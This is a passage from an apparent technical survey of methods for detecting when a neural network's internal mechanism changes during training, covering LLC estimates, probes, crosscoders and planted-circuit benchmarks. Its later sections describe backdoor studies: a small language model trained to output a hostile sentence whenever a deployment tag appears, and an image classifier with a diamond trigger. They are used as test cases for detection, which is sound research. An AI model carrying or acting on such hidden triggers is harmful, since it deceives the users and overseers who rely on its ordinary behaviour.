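The definition assumes that the weights are at a local minimum, but a checkpoint in the middle of training usually isn't at one. For example, if the loss for one parameter is (w − 1)² and the checkpoint is at w = 0, the loss at the checkpoint is 1. With nβ = 20 and γ = 100, the sampler drifts toward the minimum, and the average loss over its samples is about 0.52. The estimate is then 20 × (0.52 − 1), or roughly −10, although the parameter's true contribution at the minimum is 1/2. A larger γ reduces this error by pulling the sampler more strongly toward the checkpoint, and with a strong enough pull Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training. They consider it an open problem why the method works away from minima.

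A stronger pull also makes the estimate less sensitive to the data. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports both problems with Pythia-1B. At standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the neighborhood of the checkpoint. With a pull strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate depended almost entirely on the pull itself.

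Hoogland and colleagues warn that sampler settings tuned at the end of training may give diverging estimates at earlier checkpoints. Carroll and colleagues used the same settings for all their runs to keep the results comparable, and accepted that the sampler had not fully converged at some checkpoints.

The position of a boundary also depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether the slope is taken against training time or its logarithm, and how close to zero the slope must come. Once a researcher fixes these choices, a program can place the boundaries automatically. But if the researcher adjusts them after seeing when a circuit formed, a match between the boundaries and the circuit's formation is weak evidence that the two are related.

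Even a perfect estimate is a single number for the whole network, so if one part starts to use more of its parameters while another uses fewer, the changes can cancel and leave the curve flat. Locating a boundary also doesn't reveal what changed. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a later study that uses the same five language-model stages, still lists the main change in the fifth stage as undetermined.

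### Single heads, data subsets and larger models

Measuring a smaller part of the network can reduce cancellation. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) restricts the sampler to one attention head's weights, or calculates the loss on only one kind of text. In the two-layer language model, the heads' curves started out similar, then separated by type of head. By the end of training, heads that performed simple tasks, such as induction or matching brackets, had lower coefficients than heads that had memorized many short token sequences.

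Ji and colleagues tested whether such measurements agree with a known circuit in a much larger model. They first used interventions alone to identify a five-stage circuit in Pythia-1B for closing nested brackets. Then they measured the loss landscape around each of the model's 144 heads and MLPs at all 154 checkpoints.

They replaced the usual loss with a measure of how far the altered model's predictions depart from the checkpoint's. This quantity is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum. They also kept the samples inside a region where the predictions are preserved. These two changes address the worst problems with the standard estimator, but the result now describes which weight changes preserve the model's predictions, right or wrong, rather than which ones preserve a low loss.

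Between neighboring checkpoints, changes in a component's total curvature had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in its causal effect on the task. Much of this agreement came from a trend shared across the whole model, so a jump in one head's curvature may reflect change across the whole network and is weak evidence that this head in particular took on a new role.

Another of their measures, which counts constrained directions much as the LLC does, was more specific to each component. It followed changes in causal effect across the 144 components as a group, but not the growth of a component already in the circuit. This is a serious limitation for detecting turnover, because the count might not show a backup head already in the circuit gradually taking over the main role. Pythia-1B only partly learns the bracket task, reaching an accuracy of 0.595 at predicting closing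 brackets with four bracket types by the end of training, so the agreement could be better or worse for a skill the model has mastered.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, checked LLC estimates against how far Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters can be compressed before the loss rises by a set amount. The two should be related because storing the weights precisely enough to keep the loss within ε takes roughly λ log₂(1/ε) bits, where λ is the LLC. If ε becomes four times smaller, a parameter with loss w² needs one more bit, and one with loss w⁴ needs half a bit more.

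Models with higher estimated LLCs were harder to compress. When compression meant storing each weight at lower precision, the relationship was linear over much of training. Since nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, this is useful evidence that the estimates measure something real. It is less useful for judging stage boundaries, because two quantities can rise together over training without leveling off at the same steps. Ji and colleagues mention only one application to a larger network, a 9-billion-parameter reward model, and that work may have used a related measure instead of the LLC.

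### Boundaries as a guide to where to look

Barez and colleagues describe the evidence for the LLC as largely retrospective. Researchers have found transitions in completed runs and matched them to known events, but nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition. The usual procedure is poorly suited to prediction because recognizing that a curve has leveled off requires estimates from later checkpoints.

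A boundary can still save work in a completed run. A researcher with limited computing time could proceed as follows:

1. Estimate the LLC at the released checkpoints under several sampling settings, and keep only the boundaries that appear under most of them.
2. Retrain the model through each boundary, saving checkpoints more often.
3. On both sides of the boundary, refit the probes, apply the old ones unchanged, and run prompts on which the possible computations disagree.
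4. Do the same for a few intervals chosen at random from the quiet parts of the curve.

The fourth step tests whether the LLC helps to find the changes that matter. It has not helped if probes fail and heads change roles as often in the quiet intervals as at the boundaries. A researcher could make the test prospective by fixing the settings on one training run, then recording the boundaries of a second run before examining its probes or circuits. In Pythia, the period around step 1,000, when feature directions turn sharply, would be a natural place to start.

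Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints for their crosscoders in a similar way, but used grammatical accuracy and the cosine similarity of activations. They included one Pythia-1B checkpoint because of a small bend in accuracy at 1 billion tokens. At that checkpoint, the model had learned some kinds of agreement, such as irregular plurals, but not harder ones. Cosine similarity takes much less compute than the LLC, but a rotation of the activations would lower it even if the computation stayed the same. Using both would help, because a drop in similarity without a change in the LLC would be consistent with a coordinate change such as a rotation, although it could also mean that the model had rebuilt the computation in a way that constrained about as many parameters as before.

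Noise in the LLC estimates can also hide small internal changes. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated their estimates for the regression network with different sampling seeds, the standard deviation was 4.2, as much as eight fully constrained parameters contribute, in a network with only about 50,000. A language model could go from copying the user's opinion to guessing it from the user's background by changing a few of its hundreds of heads, and the LLC of the whole network might barely move. A researcher who skipped that part of training because the curve was flat would never test the checkpoints on either side of the change with the dairy farmer's question.

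## Test cases where the change of mechanism is known

Researchers can measure how often each method errs only in networks where they know what changed and when. The released Pythia and OLMo runs don't allow this, because nobody knows in advance which computations training replaced.

### Requirements for a fair test

A fair test needs a network that switches from one computation to another at a known step while its outputs on ordinary inputs stay the same. Comparing the full predicted probabilities is a stricter check that the outputs match than comparing accuracy, because the loss can keep falling after accuracy reaches 100%.

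The test also needs a control in which only the coordinates change. The researcher can create one by applying the same rotation R to all the directions that layers read and write, as described earlier. Normalization steps often have a separate gain for each coordinate, and the researcher first has to fold these gains into the matrices that follow. If the normalization also subtracts the mean, as in Pythia, R must leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged. The rotated model's outputs then match the original's up to rounding error, although nearly every activation has changed.

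Another control continues ordinary training for as many steps as the switch takes, but without a switch. A method raises a false alarm if it reports a new computation in either control, and it misses a real switch if it reports no new computation there.

Suppose a researcher tests a frozen probe on 20 switches, 20 rotations and 20 stretches of ordinary training, counting a loss of accuracy as an alarm. If the probe loses accuracy in 12 switches, 20 rotations and 4 ordinary stretches, it misses 40% of the switches and raises false alarms in 100% of the rotations and 20% of the ordinary stretches. Pooling the controls would give a false-alarm rate of 60% and hide that the probe fails on every rotation. A method that always raises an alarm never misses, so comparing methods by their misses is fair only when their false-alarm rates are equal. The cases should also come from separate training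 runs. Even then, a method with no false alarms in 20 runs could have a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

The table is a draft score sheet that lists the errors each method seems likely to make. Measured rates would replace the entries in the last two columns.

| Method | What counts as an alarm | Rotation only | Real switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | AUROC falls | False alarm | Miss if both computations write along the old direction |
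| Refitted probe | AUROC falls | Correct | Miss if the property stays decodable |
| Old steering direction | Its effect shrinks | False alarm | Miss if later layers still read the old direction |
| Procrustes map | Poor fit on new prompts | Correct | Miss if the cues agree on those prompts |
| Separate SAEs, matched by firing | More unmatched features than between seeds | Correct | Miss if old and new features fire together |
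| Crosscoder | One feature replaces another | Correct | Miss if one feature covers both computations |
| Circuit overlap | Lower than between repeated searches | Correct | Miss if the same heads do a new job |
| LLC | A boundary in the curve | Correct | Miss if both computations constrain as many parameters |

### Networks with a planted circuit

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 small transformers with circuits they had chosen beforehand. Their training method rewards the right internal steps as well as the right answers.

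Suppose the intended program extracts the user's stated opinion and then repeats it, and the researcher assigns the extraction to one attention head. During training, the network reads a prompt in which the user calls milk bad, but the researcher replaces this head's activation with the one from a prompt in which the user calls milk good. The program would then answer "good", so the loss penalizes the network for any other answer. Gupta and colleagues also penalize the network if its answer changes when they overwrite a component the program doesn't use. In networks trained without this second penalty, some components outside the intended circuit still had large effects.

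This procedure can separate cues that always agree in the training text by combining a stated opinion from one prompt with a background from another. A network that relies on the background would then incur the penalties. However, the procedure only requires the unused components to be harmless on inputs like those in training.

Gupta and colleagues then scored five circuit-search methods on 16 of these networks. ACDC, the edge-removal method that Makou and colleagues used on Pythia, clearly beat a version of subnetwork probing that selects whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). EAP-IG, which Tigges and colleagues used, came close to ACDC, while the simpler attribution method without integrated gradients did poorly. These scores support the choice of search method, but they come from finished networks and don't measure how well the methods track changes between checkpoints.

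### Six algorithms for one task

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tested whether activations reveal which of six known algorithms a network uses. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and check the result. The other two look for duplicates, since a list of ten without duplicates must contain every number. They used a technique from Gupta and colleagues to generate 100 networks for each algorithm, all with at least 96% accuracy.

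To compare two networks, they take a variant of one that uses the same algorithm. They then check whether the network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, allowing for a linear map. They repeat this many times and in both directions. If the network's own variant is closer in a share p of the comparisons, the score, called congruity, is

1 − |2p − 1|.

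When both networks use the same algorithm, the other network should be closer than a network's own variant about half the time, which gives a congruity of 1. If the network's own variant is closer 90% of the time, congruity is 0.2.

Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. The measure therefore distinguished algorithms that gave almost the same answers. A rotation alone wouldn't lower congruity.

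On the indirect-object task, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. The reference answer came from earlier circuit analyses, which had found different circuits in the two families. The families also differ in training text and tokenization, either of which could make their activations differ.

Congruity might give false alarms between checkpoints, indicating a change of mechanism when there was none. For the pretrained models, Sun and Toneva made variants by altering components outside the circuit. Such a variant may be closer to the original than a checkpoint 10,000 steps later is, even if training hasn't changed the algorithm. The control of ordinary further training would show how often these false alarms occur.

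Together, these two studies supply most of what a researcher would need to create a switch at a known time:

1. Train a network with the penalties for a sorting algorithm until it passes every internal check.
2. Keep the loss on the answers, but replace the internal penalties with those for a counting algorithm.
3. At each checkpoint, measure how often the network passes each algorithm's checks. This dates the switch.
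4. Train one copy for equally long with the sorting penalties, and rotate the weights of another.

Accuracy might dip during the switch, in which case the researcher could change the penalties more gradually.

### Comparing whole functions from the weights

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, did follow known changes during training. Their method, tensor similarity, works on networks that multiply linear readings of the input together instead of passing them through the usual nonlinear functions. One layer computes

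y = D[(Lx) ⊙ (Rx)],

where D, L and R are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each output is then a polynomial in the inputs. Different weights can give the same polynomial. For example, coefficients of 2 on x₁x₂ and 0 on x₂x₁ have the same effect as 1 on each, so the method averages such pairs before it compares two networks. The similarity of networks A and B is

sim(A, B) = E[A(x)·B(x)] / √(E‖A(x)‖² · E‖B(x)‖²),

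where E is the average over random inputs with independent, normally distributed coordinates. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute this from the weights alone, without running any inputs. It equals 1 only if one network's output is a fixed positive multiple of the other's on every input.

Because the coordinates vary independently, the score can distinguish cues that always agree in real data. Suppose the early network outputs the user's stated opinion a, the late one outputs the opinion b typical of the user's background, and a and b are separate inputs. Then E[ab] = 0 and the similarity is 0, even if a = b for every real user. A rotation that preserves the function leaves the score at 1, so it can't cause a false alarm. But two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways also score 1, so the measure detects a change of mechanism only if it changes the output on some inputs.

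Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a small network to classify digits in photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), starting with 0 to 4. They added the remaining digits one at a time, continued training on all ten as a control, then removed the 9 and finally restored it. When they compared only the weights responsible for the output "9", the stages with that digit, including the control, formed one group, and the stages without it formed another that was almost unrelated to the first. CKA on the outputs and a direct comparison of the weights gave much weaker signals. This is a good test of whether a method can locate a change, though testing the network on images of 9s would also have revealed the difference.

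A backdoor came closer to a silent change. A small black diamond was added to 10% of the training images, and their labels were changed to "9". The network learned to answer "9" for 96% of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. Each measure's score, Δ, is the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the change minus the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides.

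| Measure | Δ |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the change without access to the diamond trigger, but comparing outputs worked better when the trigger was already known. Neighboring checkpoints usually resemble each other more than distant ones, so Δ can be positive without any backdoor. The useful baseline is the value of Δ for the same amount of training on clean images.

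The third network learned to add numbers and take the remainder after division by 113. Such networks first memorize the training pairs, then develop a general method based on waves of particular frequencies. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, so the network's mechanism changed while its accuracy on the training pairs stayed the same. Tensor similarity separated the memorizing checkpoints from the final ones. It also showed that the network kept reorganizing after its accuracy on new pairs was perfect, while the frequencies were still settling.

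In a two-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters, tensor similarity divided the 101 training checkpoints into distinct periods, whereas other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. Nobody had planted or independently identified a change of mechanism in this model, so those periods can't count as hits or false alarms.

### In-context learning that gives way to memory

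Some networks replace one solution with another without researchers planting the change. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed a 12-layer transformer eight handwritten characters, each with a label, then asked it to label another character. The network could copy the label from a matching character, which always appeared among the eight, or memorize it, since each character kept the same label throughout training.

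Singh and colleagues told these solutions apart with two kinds of prompt. They gave the characters new labels at random in one kind, so that only copying could work, and left out any matching character in the other, so that only memory could work. Copying developed and then faded over as many as 50 million training steps, while answers from memory slowly improved. Accuracy on ordinary training prompts stayed at 100%. An earlier study of the same setup had stopped at 500,000 steps, before copying reached its peak.

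Of the natural examples, this one comes closest to the switch a fair test needs, although it is gradual and the training loss keeps falling. Copying faded less, and may have persisted indefinitely, when training penalized large weights, so a researcher could compare runs with and without the switch. This control is imperfect because the penalty also changes the weights in other ways. Singh and colleagues had only preliminary evidence about the circuits involved.

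*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traces the circuits in a simpler setting, where two-layer transformers read sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of K fixed tables that give the probability of each symbol following another. A network can predict the next symbol by counting which symbols have followed the current one earlier in the sequence, a method that also works for new tables. It can also identify which of the K tables produced the sequence and use the probabilities stored in its weights.

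With fewer than about 94 tables, the networks memorized without ever learning to count pairs in this way, but with more, they learned to count first. Gibson and colleagues estimate that memory eventually replaces counting if there are fewer than about 7,000 tables. The time this takes grows roughly as (7,000 − K)⁻², where K is the number of tables, so the switch should take about nine times as long with 5,000 tables as with 1,000. A researcher could therefore choose K to place the switch early or late in a run.

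In both solutions, the first attention layer attends to the preceding symbol, but the second layer's function differs. When the network counts, the second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads what followed them. When the network uses memory, the layer averages information from the whole sequence into a vector that identifies the table, which the final MLP uses to predict the next symbol. When Gibson and colleagues patched this vector from a sequence generated by one table into a sequence generated by another, the predictions followed the table the vector came from.

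A method's score on this switch would depend on which part of the network it measures. A probe for the preceding symbol after the first layer would probably keep working throughout, even though the network as a whole had replaced its computation. The second layer's attention pattern would reveal the change. The outputs also change somewhat, because memorizing lowers the training loss below what counting can achieve. Carroll and colleagues' regression transformers, whose LLC sometimes spiked at a similar switch, have the same limitation.

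When the number of tables is near 94, the solution that develops depends on chance. Among 64 networks trained on the same data with different seeds, some soon learned to count, while others still had not after 50,000 steps. Researchers could also use such networks to test whether a method can distinguish mechanisms when the training data are identical.

### Suppressed rules that remain in use

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, created a known case in which a model loses a behavior but keeps its representation. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand into any of several pairs of lower-level symbols, much as different phrases can express one idea. In the main experiment, each symbol had six possible expansions. They then fine-tuned the transformers on sequences that used only three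 of them.

The networks soon stopped producing the deleted expansions. To test the representation, Luo and colleagues replaced an allowed expansion in the input with a deleted one with the same meaning, and compared the activations for the two inputs. Both inputs are run through the same checkpoint, so the comparison doesn't need a map between checkpoints. The activations stayed almost identical until the networks had trained for orders of magnitude more steps. During that time, the networks still predicted the right continuation after a deleted expansion, so they were using the information as well as storing it.

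The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate η. Each optimizer step moves a weight by about η, so t steps in a consistent direction move it by about ηt, while t random steps move it by about η√t. The time needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. The time for the behavior to disappear scaled as 1/η, and the time for the representation to disappear scaled as 1/η². With a learning rate one-tenth as large, the behavior would take 10 times as long to disappear and the representation 100 times as long. The representation seems to have faded through accumulated noise, without training pressure to remove it.

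When Luo and colleagues added a pull toward the pretrained weights, the networks stopped using the deleted expansions just as quickly but could keep the representation. Runs with and without this pull would make a good test for refitted probes, which should stay accurate only in the runs with the pull, even though the outputs change in the same way in both. The result also shows why a control run of ordinary further training has to last as long as the change under study, since representations can fade from noise alone.

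The pattern reappeared in an 8-layer model that had learned English and French and was then trained only on English. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only after that. If French returned to the training data before the deterioration, the model recovered it immediately. If French returned later, the model relearned it much more slowly. Results were similar for English and Turkish. Luo and colleagues saw this separation between behavior and representation only in limited cases in Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned to prefer one style of code formatting.

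### Planted behaviors and beliefs

Researchers can also plant a behavior that appears only after a trigger. In one test, a team trained a 33-million-parameter children's-story model to repeat a hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. The team then applied stage-wise model diffing, an Anthropic method that fine-tunes a feature dictionary in stages. Their crosscoders spanned the layers of a single model instead of several checkpoints.

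They started from a crosscoder for the original model on ordinary stories and took two routes to crosscoders for the altered model on triggered text. One route changed the text and then the model, and the other changed the model and then the text. For each feature, they measured how far its direction turned in the second step of each route. Among the active features that turned most on both routes, 71% responded mainly to the tag or the hostile sentence in at least one of the two final crosscoders.

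This figure is the share of flagged features that were relevant, so it doesn't measure how many relevant features the method missed. Some of the other 29% responded to words such as "Summary", which structure the prompts and could matter indirectly. The two routes sometimes gave the same feature different meanings. Fine-tuning the model on harmless text would show how many features turn that far anyway.

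Installed beliefs provide a test on larger models. *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) instills behaviors such as favoring animal welfare by training models on invented documents that describe a fictional reality. As a side effect, the models began to treat unrelated made-up names as real. The paper compares training the post-trained model directly with grafting, which trains the base model on the documents and adds the resulting weight change to the post-trained model.

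They fitted probes for the truth of statements on each unmodified model and applied them unchanged to the modified ones. The table also shows, in percentage points, how much more probability the models gave to real names than to made-up ones when asked whether each one exists.

| Model | Qwen3-14B, frozen probe AUROC | Qwen3-14B, gap in answers | Llama-3.3-70B, frozen probe AUROC | Llama-3.3-70B, gap in answers |
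|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.84 | 87 | 0.84 | 78 |
| Direct training | 0.65 | 31 | 0.82 | 23 |
| Grafting | 0.75 | 70 | 0.83 | 66 |

Direct training changed both models' answers by about the same amount, but the frozen probe lost accuracy only on Qwen. Llama may have kept an internal distinction that its answers no longer reflected. Alternatively, AUROC may have missed a real change because it measures only ranking. On another probe measure, the difference between real and made-up names in Llama fell from 28.6 to 11.1 points.

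The loss on Qwen also can't count as a hit or a false alarm, because the researchers know which documents they trained the model on but not which computation those documents changed. The probe may have correctly detected that the model had become confused about what is real, or the truth direction may have moved.

Grafting could still be useful for building test cases, because a researcher can add the same weight change to different checkpoints. Nutter and colleagues trained one such change on OLMo 3 32B before post-training and applied it at several later stages. A researcher could add such a change at a chosen point in a real training sequence and see which methods detect it. The model's answers would change too, so this would not test whether a method can detect a change of mechanism that leaves the answers the same.

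### Scores in small and large networks

Circuit searches have been scored against planted circuits, and congruity against known algorithms, but only in finished networks. Tensor similarity has the clearest results on known changes during training, but it doesn't work on Pythia or OLMo because their nonlinear functions prevent the exact calculation. The probe and crosscoder results above come from changes that also altered the outputs, at least on some prompts. None of these experiments gives the miss and false-alarm rates needed for the score sheet.

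A method's success in a small network is weak evidence that it will work in a large one. Gupta and colleagues note that their networks perform only one task each and have too few features for several to share directions, as features often do in language models. Large models also have more backup circuits, so a method that finds the only circuit in a small network may find just one of several in a large one. Even among large models, Qwen and Llama gave different results on the same frozen-probe test.

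Some failures on small networks carry over to large ones. If a method reports a new mechanism when a small network's coordinates rotate, because it measures along a fixed direction, it will make the same error at any size. Researchers can also measure this error directly on large models, since the rotation control needs no training. They could rotate the weights of Pythia-12B, confirm that its outputs are unchanged, and count how many of their methods report a new mechanism.
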